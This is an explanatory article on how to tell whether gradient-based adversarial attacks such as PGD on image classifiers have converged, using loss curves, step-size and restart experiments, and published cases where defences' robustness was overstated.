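# How to tell whether a gradient-based adversarial attack has converged, and when the signs mislead

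## What is a gradient-based attack, and why does it matter whether it has finished?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An attacker might, for instance, take a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and change every pixel by an amount most people would not notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label. An adversarial attack is the procedure that searches for such an alteration. A gradient-based attack calculates how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel (the gradient), changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats.

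Researchers run these attacks mostly on their own models or on each other's, to measure how much tampering a model withstands. If an attack stops searching too early, the model looks more robust than it is, and researchers can't tell from the final number that this has happened.

Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack, which searches for failures directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

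Every attack needs a limit on what it may change, because an attacker without one could paste a dog over the cat. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The most common rule caps the change to each pixel value separately, and the largest of those changes is called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses that budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose images are larger. Such budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same for every image within reach.

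*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images a standard attack produces with it. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind do not match real threats very well, but defend them because a precise rule makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic tampering.

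The other half of the rule concerns what the attacker knows. White-box access means complete knowledge of the model, including all its parameters, which lets the attacker compute exact gradients. It is also the cautious assumption for a tester, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands less informed ones, while the reverse does not hold.

### The objective and the step

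With the budget fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Write x for the original image, y for its true class and x′ for the altered image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

L is the attack objective, or attack loss, a number that should rise as the model gets closer to a mistake. The two most common choices of L both start from the logits z₁, z₂, …, which are the scores a classifier computes, one per class, before it turns them into probabilities.

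The cross-entropy objective is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the image to increase this quantity, which developers normally minimize when they train a classifier.

The margin objective, as used here, is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so it is negative while the model is right and positive when it is wrong. It goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which lists seven candidate objectives, each meant to cross zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the highest margin in the allowed region is therefore positive if any adversarial example exists within the budget.

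Cross-entropy has no such threshold once there are more than two classes. Suppose the true class has probability 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over nine classes and wrong if 0.5 of it is on one class, but the cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. The margin is also often easier to maximize, because logits tend to vary roughly linearly with the input. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) notes that the loss can vary exponentially.

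The standard way to do the climbing is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the attack goes uphill.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. For the ℓ∞ budget, one step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ].

The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel value, and the attack keeps only the sign of each entry, which determines whether that value moves up or down. Every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest allowed value.

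Take an image with two pixels, a = 120 and b = 3 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Let the toy model have two classes and the margin

0.10 · (a − 120) − 0.05 · (b − 3) − 0.90.

The gradient is (0.10, −0.05) everywhere, so its signs are always (+, −): raise a, lower b. The first step gives (122, 1). The second proposes (124, −1). Both values are within 8 of where they started, but no pixel can be darker than 0, so the projection sets b to 0 and the step ends at (124, 0). The whole run looks like this:

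| Step | a | b | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 122 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 124 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 126 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 128 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 128 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.72 |

At step 4 the margin turns positive and the model misclassifies the image. At step 5 the update would take a to 130, but the budget caps it at 128, and nothing changes after that. An evaluator who had allowed only three steps would have counted the model as correct on this image under attack.

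Because the toy model is linear, a single step of size 8 would have reached (128, 0). This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting image may point the wrong way a few levels further on. PGD therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist 7-step PGD, at a budget of 8. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Accuracy fell because the search was more thorough, not because the network had changed.

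### Why an unfinished attack flatters the model

Those percentages are robust accuracies. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. There are too many alterations to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with a budget of 8 most of them can take 17 levels, which makes up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images to try. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. So evaluators run an attack and report the share of images on which it failed.

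That reported share is an upper bound on the true one. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model and checking that it lies within the budget. But when an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed one, and the results look the same in both cases. A step size that is too large, an objective that is hard to optimise, an unlucky starting point or too few steps can each make a vulnerable image look safe. None of them can make a safe image look vulnerable, so optimisation error can only inflate the reported share.

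Training a model is also a gradient search, but developers have a stronger incentive to run it for long enough. If they stop too early, they usually get a worse model and can see this at once in the test results. (Stopping early can sometimes help by preventing a model from fitting quirks of its training data, which developers can also see in the test results.) But when developers attack their own defence, stopping too early makes the defence's results look better.

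Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the ordinary loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the true worst-case loss. Testing on more images reduces the random error in both estimates, but only a better search reduces the bias.

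They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss a given attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but a stronger attack reduced this to below 10%.

This problem was common. Carlini (2018) reported in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that over half of the defence papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had significantly overstated their defences' robustness. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

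Too few steps explain only part of this. Croce and Hein also blame badly chosen step sizes, the cross-entropy objective, a lack of variety among attacks, and gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples remain. But sometimes too few steps are the only problem. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence built from several networks that vote, which its designers had tested with 10 steps of PGD. On a sample of 100 images, the defence classified 48% correctly under the original attack and 0% when the attack used 100 steps.

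### What "converged" can mean

The obvious remedy is to make sure the attack has converged before believing its result. But "converged" has several meanings, and an attack can meet one without meeting another.

Convergence can mean that the attack loss, either for one image or averaged over many, has stopped rising. This is the sense most similar to a flattened training curve. Pintor and colleagues judge convergence this way, by measuring how much of the attack's total progress came in its last few steps.

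Convergence can also mean that the success rate has stopped rising, or equivalently, that robust accuracy has stopped falling. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps and continuing until the plot levels off. The success rate is closer to the number an evaluator publishes, but it is a coarser signal because each image counts only as broken or not broken. In the two-pixel example, the success rate is zero at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that plot would show no progress, even though the margin climbs from −0.90 to −0.15 and is one step from crossing. Average loss can also mislead, because cross-entropy can keep rising for a long time on images the model already gets wrong, which raises the average without breaking any new images.

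An attack that has levelled off in either way has converged in the ordinary technical sense, meaning that more steps of the same method would not noticeably improve the result. This does not mean it has found the worst case, which is the highest value of the objective anywhere in the allowed region. A search that only goes uphill can stop on a low hill, or on flat ground where the gradient gives no direction, and a new run from another starting point (a restart) may reach a higher value.

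The evaluator wants to know the worst case because robust accuracy is defined by it. In the toy example, the margin is linear, so its maximum must lie at the corner (128, 0), and the attack has reached it. For a real network, there is usually no such argument, and Mądry and colleagues say that one can never be certain a given attack has found the "most adversarial" example.

The closest thing to an independent check on an attack is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration can fool the model on a given image. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein's survey includes a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for which the two bounds are close. Its designers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy from their own attacks. The stronger attacks lowered that to 93.96%, and certificates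 guarantee 93.32%, so even a perfect attack could lower the estimate by at most 0.64 points. But the designers had trained this model with certification in mind. Croce and colleagues warn that for models trained without it, certificates often fall far below the true robustness. The gap is then too wide to show whether an attack has finished or only stopped.

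## What does an attack's loss curve show, and how far does the comparison with training go?

Few models come with a tight certificate, so evaluators usually judge an attack by its own progress. They plot the attack objective against the number of steps and look at the shape of this attack loss curve. Developers do the same with the training loss, which should fall, unlike the attack objective, and they have rules of thumb for reading its curve.

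If the loss curve is still improving, neither training nor an attack has finished, and the obvious remedy is more steps. For training, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, teaches in its course that a model has converged once its loss and accuracy level off, and that developers can then start using it. This can be premature, because *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) describes losses that stall for a long time and then start falling again. For an attack, a flat curve means only that this search, with these settings, has stopped making progress.

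Google's lesson *Overfitting* suggests fixing a training loss curve that oscillates by lowering the learning rate (the step size of training), removing bad examples, or starting again from a tiny set of trustworthy ones. Only the advice on step size applies to an attack on one image, because the attack has no dataset to clean. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss for a single input and trying a smaller step if the loss does not move mostly in the right direction.

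Training can also diverge, which means the loss rises sharply and stays high. Google's lesson lists invalid numbers and bursts of outliers in the data as possible causes. A learning rate that is too high can also cause it. An attack can't diverge in this way, because the projection returns the image to the allowed region after every step. If the attack objective still keeps getting worse, the step may be far too large or the code may contain a mistake, such as a gradient with the wrong sign.

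In slides from 2021, Pintor and colleagues measured two of these shapes. For the first, they used the angle at the bend of the curve, which is near 90° if the loss moved quickly and then levelled off, and near 180° if it is still moving in a straight line. For the second, they added up all the movement in the wrong direction, where a large total is a sign that the attack is jumping around.

### The loss plots of Mądry and colleagues

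In 2017 it was not obvious that PGD could maximize a neural network's loss, because that loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they started 20 runs of PGD from random points within the budget and plotted the cross-entropy at each step. The loss rose and then leveled off after a few steps, and the 20 runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. The final losses were much lower for networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training) than for ordinary ones.

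They then repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five example images, continuing each run until its loss plateaued. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, but the runs had found many different altered images, at separate peaks of about the same height. These end points lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two of them.

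Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much higher local maxima of the loss than PGD does. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought such attacks would rarely find them. If the conjecture holds, a flat loss curve is good evidence that the attack is close to the worst case.

But small differences in loss between peaks can still matter for accuracy, as the paper's own results show. On its robust MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD from one starting point left 93.2% of images correctly classified, and 20 starting points reduced this to 90.4%. With 100 steps, the extra starting points reduced it from 91.8% to 89.3%. An image near the threshold needs only a slightly higher peak to be misclassified, and histograms for five images can't show how often that happens across a test set.

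A later evaluation on CIFAR-10 had a similar result. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts changed a model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, so the attack appeared to have converged. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and measured 52.9%. The two figures come from different samples, but the sampling error for 1,000 images is only about 3 points either way, so the restarts probably caused at least part of the drop.

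### One curve for training, one for every input in an attack

Training a model is one optimisation problem. The developer wants a single set of weights that works well on average, so the loss is an average. Attacking 1,000 images is 1,000 separate problems, each with its own loss curve, and progress on one image doesn't help with the others. Averaging the curves is convenient, but each search is designed to raise only the loss on its own image.

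Suppose that over the last ten steps 980 of the 1,000 curves are flat, while the other 20 each gain 0.05. The mean then rises by 20 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is too small to see on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 2. But if the objective is the margin and the model still classifies those 20 images correctly, any of them at −0.03 could cross zero within another ten steps at the same pace. If all 20 cross, robust accuracy falls by two percentage points.

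Papers often claim improvements as small as two points. The mean can also hide movement in opposite directions. If the searches are jumping back and forth, so that half the images gain 0.1 in a step and the other half lose 0.1, the mean is flat although no search has settled.

An evaluator who checks the loss curves of five of the 1,000 images, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of missing all 20 that are still improving. Having a 95% chance of including at least one would take about 140 images. Since the attack calculates the loss for every image anyway, it is easier to record all the curves and count how many are still improving.

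The success rate can't fill this gap, because it can stay the same while images move towards the threshold, as in the two-pixel example. Hugging Face notes that accuracy curves in training look like staircases for the same reason.

### The gradient need not vanish

In the textbook picture of training, the gradient shrinks to zero as the search approaches a minimum. An attack has to stop at the edge of the allowed region even if the loss would keep rising beyond it, so its gradient can stay large. In the two-pixel example, the gradient was the same at the final corner as at the starting image, although no permitted change could raise the margin further. A stopping rule therefore has to account for which changes the budget still allows, because one that required a small gradient would never have ended this attack.

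In real training, though, the gradient does not always shrink as the textbook picture suggests. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the gradient over several training runs. With good optimisers, it fell as theory predicts on CIFAR-10 and on the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2, another language model, and it rose on ImageNet, even though the optimisers were making consistent progress on both. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, presents evidence that the weights may still be moving a long way through flat regions when the loss appears to have converged. So a gradient that shrinks towards zero is an unreliable sign of completion in training too. The difference is that a large gradient at the end of an attack can be normal, and we can explain exactly why.

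### Steps that don't shrink

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. PGD's sign steps stay the same size, so if the loss peak lies between two points that the attack can reach, the attack will keep stepping back and forth over it.

Take a single pixel with a starting value of 120, a budget of 8, and the margin

0.02 − 0.04 · (a − 121.25)².

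The margin peaks at a = 121.25, where it is +0.02, so an adversarial example exists. The attack sees a positive gradient below 121.25 and a negative one above it. With three different step sizes, the margin develops as follows:

| Step | Step size 2 | Step size 1 | Step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0425 | −0.0425 | −0.0425 |
| 1 | −0.0025 | +0.0175 | −0.0025 |
| 2 | −0.0425 | −0.0025 | +0.0175 |
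| 3 | −0.0025 | +0.0175 | +0.0175 |
| 4 | −0.0425 | −0.0025 | +0.0175 |

With a step size of 2, the attack alternates between 120 and 122 and never succeeds. With a step size of 1, it succeeds at every odd step and fails at every even step, so the result depends on when it stops. With a step size of 0.5, it still alternates between two values, 121 and 121.5, but both fool the model.

Something very similar happens on real models. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, compares loss curves for five samples. With fixed steps, both PGD and a variant with momentum improved normally at first, but after 100 to 200 steps the loss began to oscillate and the attack alternated between success and failure. Gradually shrinking the step size reduced the oscillation and gave a stable result. Five samples is a small number, but the finding fits Croce and Hein's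 point that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which have no false peaks to get stuck on.

Oscillation is often harmless in training. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) studies step sizes too large for gradient descent to settle at a stationary point, and notes that the training loss can go up and down from step to step but still fall in the long run. The flat parts of a training curve can also depend on the step size. When Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network, its loss on attacked images dropped sharply each time they reduced the training step size. An evaluator whose attack has levelled off should therefore try a smaller step as well as more steps.

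When the loss oscillates, it also matters which image the attack returns. For training, Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* advises developers to judge a run by the best validation result it reached. An attack should likewise return the best image it found. However, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, even if it no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. In the table above, an attack with a step size of 1 that stopped after four steps would report a failure. Plotting the best-so-far curve, which can never fall, avoids mistaking an attack that succeeded and then lost the successful image for one that made no progress.

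### No validation curve

During training, developers usually also plot the validation loss, which is the loss on data that the model has not trained on. The training loss can keep falling while the model overfits, or memorises quirks of its training data. If the validation loss rises at the same time, the model is probably overfitting.

An attack on a single image has no equivalent of the held-out data that developers use to check a model during training. Overfitting isn't a problem, because the evaluator only needs an altered image that fools this one model, but the evaluator also has no independent check on the attack's progress. Developers also have an idea of how low the loss can go, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero. The evaluator doesn't know the corresponding limit for an attack, because the attack is meant to find the highest loss within the budget. A search that levels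 off at 0.4 can produce the same curve whether the maximum is 0.45 or 4.

Attacks that run on a surrogate, a stand-in for a model that is hard to differentiate, are a partial exception. The evaluator can also calculate the loss on the real model. If the loss rises on the surrogate but not on the real model, the attack is optimizing the wrong objective. Pintor and colleagues flag every input where the attack fools the surrogate but not the real model. Comparing the two models can expose a bad surrogate, but it can't reveal a higher maximum that the search missed on both.

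### Do similar curves hide different robustness?

Durgule (2026) concludes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that an attack's loss curve does not reliably show how robust the model is, which is a separate question from whether the attack has finished. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested one small network design on one dataset, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes).

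Durgule trained three versions of the network. One saw only ordinary images, and the other two trained on a mix of ordinary and attacked images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD with three restarts on all 10,000 test images:

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
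| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded the loss at every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 images per model, using only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and one random starting point per image. The ordinary model's average loss rose rapidly. The two robust models had similar, much lower curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440. The average losses levelled off before the last step, which Durgule takes as evidence that 20 steps were enough. However, a flat average is weak evidence for this, as the example with 1,000 images shows.

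Durgule contrasts this small difference in loss with a difference of almost 60 points in robust accuracy, 8.35% against 68.24%, and concludes that average loss does not reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones. But the two differences come from different attack budgets. The published loss curves are from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models score 72.98% and 75.26%, while the 60-point difference appears only at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, then, similar losses went with similar robustness, which is consistent with loss being a decent guide. Testing the claim properly would require the loss curves at ε = 0.2. Durgule recorded those attacks too, but presents only the curves at 0.1.

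The general warning is still correct, although Durgule's experiment isn't an example of it. Two models can have the same average loss after an attack but different robust accuracies. Suppose two models each classify images into two classes, and both have an average cross-entropy of 0.44 after the attack. The first has a loss of 0.44 on every image, so it gives the true class a probability of about 0.64 each time and classifies every image correctly. The second has a loss of 0.05 on 80% of images, which it classifies correctly, and 2.0 on the other 20%, which it misclassifies. Their robust accuracies are 100% and 80%.

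Durgule prefers another measure, the number of steps until the model first gets an image wrong. The ordinary model mostly failed at the first step. Durgule describes the failures of the model trained at 0.1 as scattered over the run, and says that many images survived the whole attack on the model trained at 0.2. This measure should track robustness, because the share of images that never fail is itself a form of robust accuracy. The sharp contrast between the two robust models is harder to explain. Dividing their robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by their accuracy without an attack suggests that about 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survive, so most images should have lasted to the end on both models. Durgule gives no counts to resolve this.

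The two robust models did differ clearly in how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Durgule measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, although the second average rose later in the run. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, treats low similarity between the first two gradients as a sign of a distorted loss surface, where the initial gradient no longer predicts the path of the attack.

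Durgule concludes that a model can be robust without having stable gradients. That may be right, but a distorted loss surface is also harder to search, so 20 fixed-size steps might have missed more adversarial examples on the model trained at 0.2 than on the other model. The attack would then have overstated that model's robustness. Running Croce and Hein's attack ensemble on both models would help settle this, but Durgule leaves it to future work.

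## How many steps and restarts are enough?

The simplest way to check whether an attack has taken enough steps is to run it for longer. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps once the plot of success rate against steps has levelled off, and confirming that the success rate does not rise.

Making the plot takes no more compute than its longest run. With a fixed step size, the first 100 steps of a 200-step attack are the same as a 100-step attack from the same starting point, so the evaluator only needs to record the step at which each image first fools the model.

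Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite cases that took a million. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### The fewest steps that could work

Each PGD step moves a pixel value by at most the step size α, so a pixel needs at least ε/α steps to get from its original value to the edge of the budget ε, and at least 2ε/α steps to get from one edge to the other (rounding up in both cases). With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, those minimums are 4 and 8 steps. This is why Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps needed is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size.

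When the attack starts from a random point, it needs enough steps to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, because some pixels will start near the wrong edge. With fewer steps, the attack can't reach part of the allowed region, however vulnerable the model is.

Both minimums hold only if each pixel moves in one direction throughout. On a real network the gradient often changes sign along the way, so the attack needs extra steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) used 2.5 × ε/α steps, 25% more than are needed to cross the full width. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, this is 10 steps. The paper used this formula for adversarial training, where every training image is attacked many times and each attack must therefore use little compute. For testing, it used 200 steps.

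### Doubling on a real series

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) swapped the ReLU activation function, a standard component with a sharp kink, for smooth alternatives, then trained the resulting image classifiers on attacked ImageNet images. To check their evaluation, they attacked one of these networks using four step counts. The last column below shows each drop in accuracy divided by the number of times the step count doubled.

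| Steps | Robust accuracy | Drop since previous row | Average drop per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.7% | – | – |
| 10 | 43.7% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 42.7% | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 200 | 42.3% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

An evaluator who had chosen 5 steps would have failed the doubling test badly. Xie and colleagues used a budget of 4 and a step size of 1 for their main 200-step attack. If their shorter attacks used the same step size, the arithmetic above may explain the failure, because 5 steps were too few to cross a region 8 levels wide.

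Accuracy was not measured at 20 steps, but if the attack keeps each successful perturbation it finds, extra steps can't raise accuracy. The 20-step accuracy should therefore lie between 43.7% and 42.7%, so doubling from 10 steps would have lowered it by at most one point. By the same reasoning, doubling from 50 steps would have lowered it by at most 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues consider the attack converged at 200 steps, but testing that in the same way would require a 400-step run.

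Read strictly, the test requires no improvement at all, which is more than most evaluations need. The smooth network scores 42.3% and the ReLU version 33.0%, so an error of 0.4 points hardly affects the 9.3-point gap. The same error would matter a lot when comparing two defences half a point apart.

The choice of axis also affects how flat the curve looks. On a linear axis from 0 to 200 steps, this series looks flat from about step 50 because the last 0.4 points are spread over 150 steps. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the number of steps takes up the same width, the curve still has a visible slope.

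### Evaluations that stopped too soon

Pintor and colleagues give two examples of published defences whose designers tested them with too few steps. One is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s, with more 1s for brighter pixels. Its designers tested it with 7 steps of PGD. But Xie and colleagues list it among the defences that mask gradients, so more steps alone might not have revealed its weakness.

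The other is ensemble diversity, the voting defence whose accuracy fell from 48% at 10 steps to 0% at 100. The test used only 100 images, so the true figure at 100 steps could be about 3%, but not close to 48%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 100 would have revealed a drop of at least 12 points at one or more of those four increases. That drop might not have come at the first increase, which is a reason to keep adding steps after a single doubling that changes nothing.

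The best-documented cases involve a family of defences called logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar logits to the original and attacked versions of each image. It claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to make the model output one particular wrong class.

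Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first ran the designers' own evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, which reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class on 98.6% of images.

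They also plotted the attack loss for a single image. The attack needed more steps to succeed on the defended network than on an ordinary one, and they found the same pattern for images in general. At the full budget, though, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy. The defence had only slowed the attack down, and 20 steps were too few to show this.

The defence's designers accepted the result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in the defence paper came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released model and doesn't directly refute the 27.9%.

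Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the whole family on several datasets. It includes two cheaper methods that don't need attacked images for training: clean logit pairing, which encourages similar logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing, which discourages large logits. These are some of their results for 1,000 MNIST images, with a budget of 76.5 levels out of 255:

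| Model | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The default attack, shown in the left-hand column, needs 30 of its 40 steps to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. With a step size of 50, two steps are enough. Because Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together, we can't attribute the drop between the first two columns to either change alone. The drop between the last two columns comes entirely from the extra starting points, and for logit squeezing it is 34 points.

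Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a model that adversarial logit pairing's designers had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% with 10 steps to 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. The method did better in other tests. On MNIST, a model that combined it with adversarial training kept 89.9% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 88.2% for adversarial training alone. They conclude that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, though much less than its designers had claimed.

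### What restarts add

A longer run usually stays on the loss peak it has already climbed, while a restart may find a higher one. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks for the model trained with clean logit pairing.

They also ran the attack on this model from 10,000 starting points per image and plotted histograms of the final cross-entropy. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.30, as the level at which success is certain. At that level the true class has a probability of 0.1, so the other nine classes share 0.9, and at least one of them has at least 0.1. For some images, the attack reached this level only from a good starting point.

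How success grows with the number of starts follows from a simple formula. If each random start has a probability p of breaking a particular image, the chance that at least one of r starts breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

If each start independently has probability p = 0.01 of breaking an image, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 starts, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. An image that most starts would break needs only a few of them, while an image with a small p needs roughly 1/p.

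A test set contains both kinds, which makes the success rate deceptive. Suppose 100 images are all vulnerable, but p is 0.5 for half of them and 0.001 for the other half:

| Starts | Images broken (expected) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 100 |

Doubling the number of starts from 10 to 20 breaks about half an image more on average, so the evaluator would usually see no change, stop, and count half of the vulnerable images as robust.

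Carlini and colleagues say that earlier work found at least 10 random starting points effective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines a series of published defences, notes that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. A few starts may be enough on a well-behaved model, but Mosbach and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST model by 4.7 points when they increased the number of starts from one to 10,000. Their strongest attack allows up to 2 million gradient calculations per image, although an evaluator can avoid many of them by dropping each image as soon as one run finds an adversarial example for it.

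### When doubling changes nothing

The doubling test can miss slow progress even with a single starting point. If an image's margin starts at −0.5 and rises by 0.001 per step, it reaches −0.4 after 100 steps, −0.3 after 200 and −0.1 after 400, and crosses zero just after step 500. An evaluator who doubles from 100 to 200 steps, or from 200 to 400, will see no change in the success rate. They will find that the attack succeeds on this image only when they double from 400 to 800.

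Two runs can also agree because they share a fault. A doubled run normally keeps the same objective, step size and gradient calculation, so if one of these is unsuitable, it weakens both runs.

Croce and Hein ran PGD on the margin objective with 100 steps and five starts, changing only the step size. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget, 44.8% with a quarter and 46.5% with twice the budget. On a model by Wang and Zhang, the same settings gave 69.6%, 69.1% and 61.0%. The largest step therefore gave the weakest attack on the first model and the strongest, by 8 points, on the second. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several step sizes for this reason, and some attacks now adjust the step size automatically.

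A model's true accuracy under attack is usually unknown, but Shaeiri and colleagues give an example where it is obvious. They trained an MNIST model with a perturbation budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guessing, which is about 10% for ten digits. Yet their model scored 80% against the attack they had used in training, which had a step size of 0.05 and, by their formula, 25 steps.

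With 1,000 steps of 0.01, accuracy fell to 30%, which was still about 20 points too high even though the steps were enough to cross the allowed region ten times. The attack got closer to the true accuracy only when it used the gradient's actual values instead of their signs and ran for 2,000 steps, which brought accuracy down to between 14% and 20%. The same changes had no significant effect on a model trained with a budget of 0.4. That is some evidence that that model's robustness was real, though it's weaker than knowing the true accuracy in advance.

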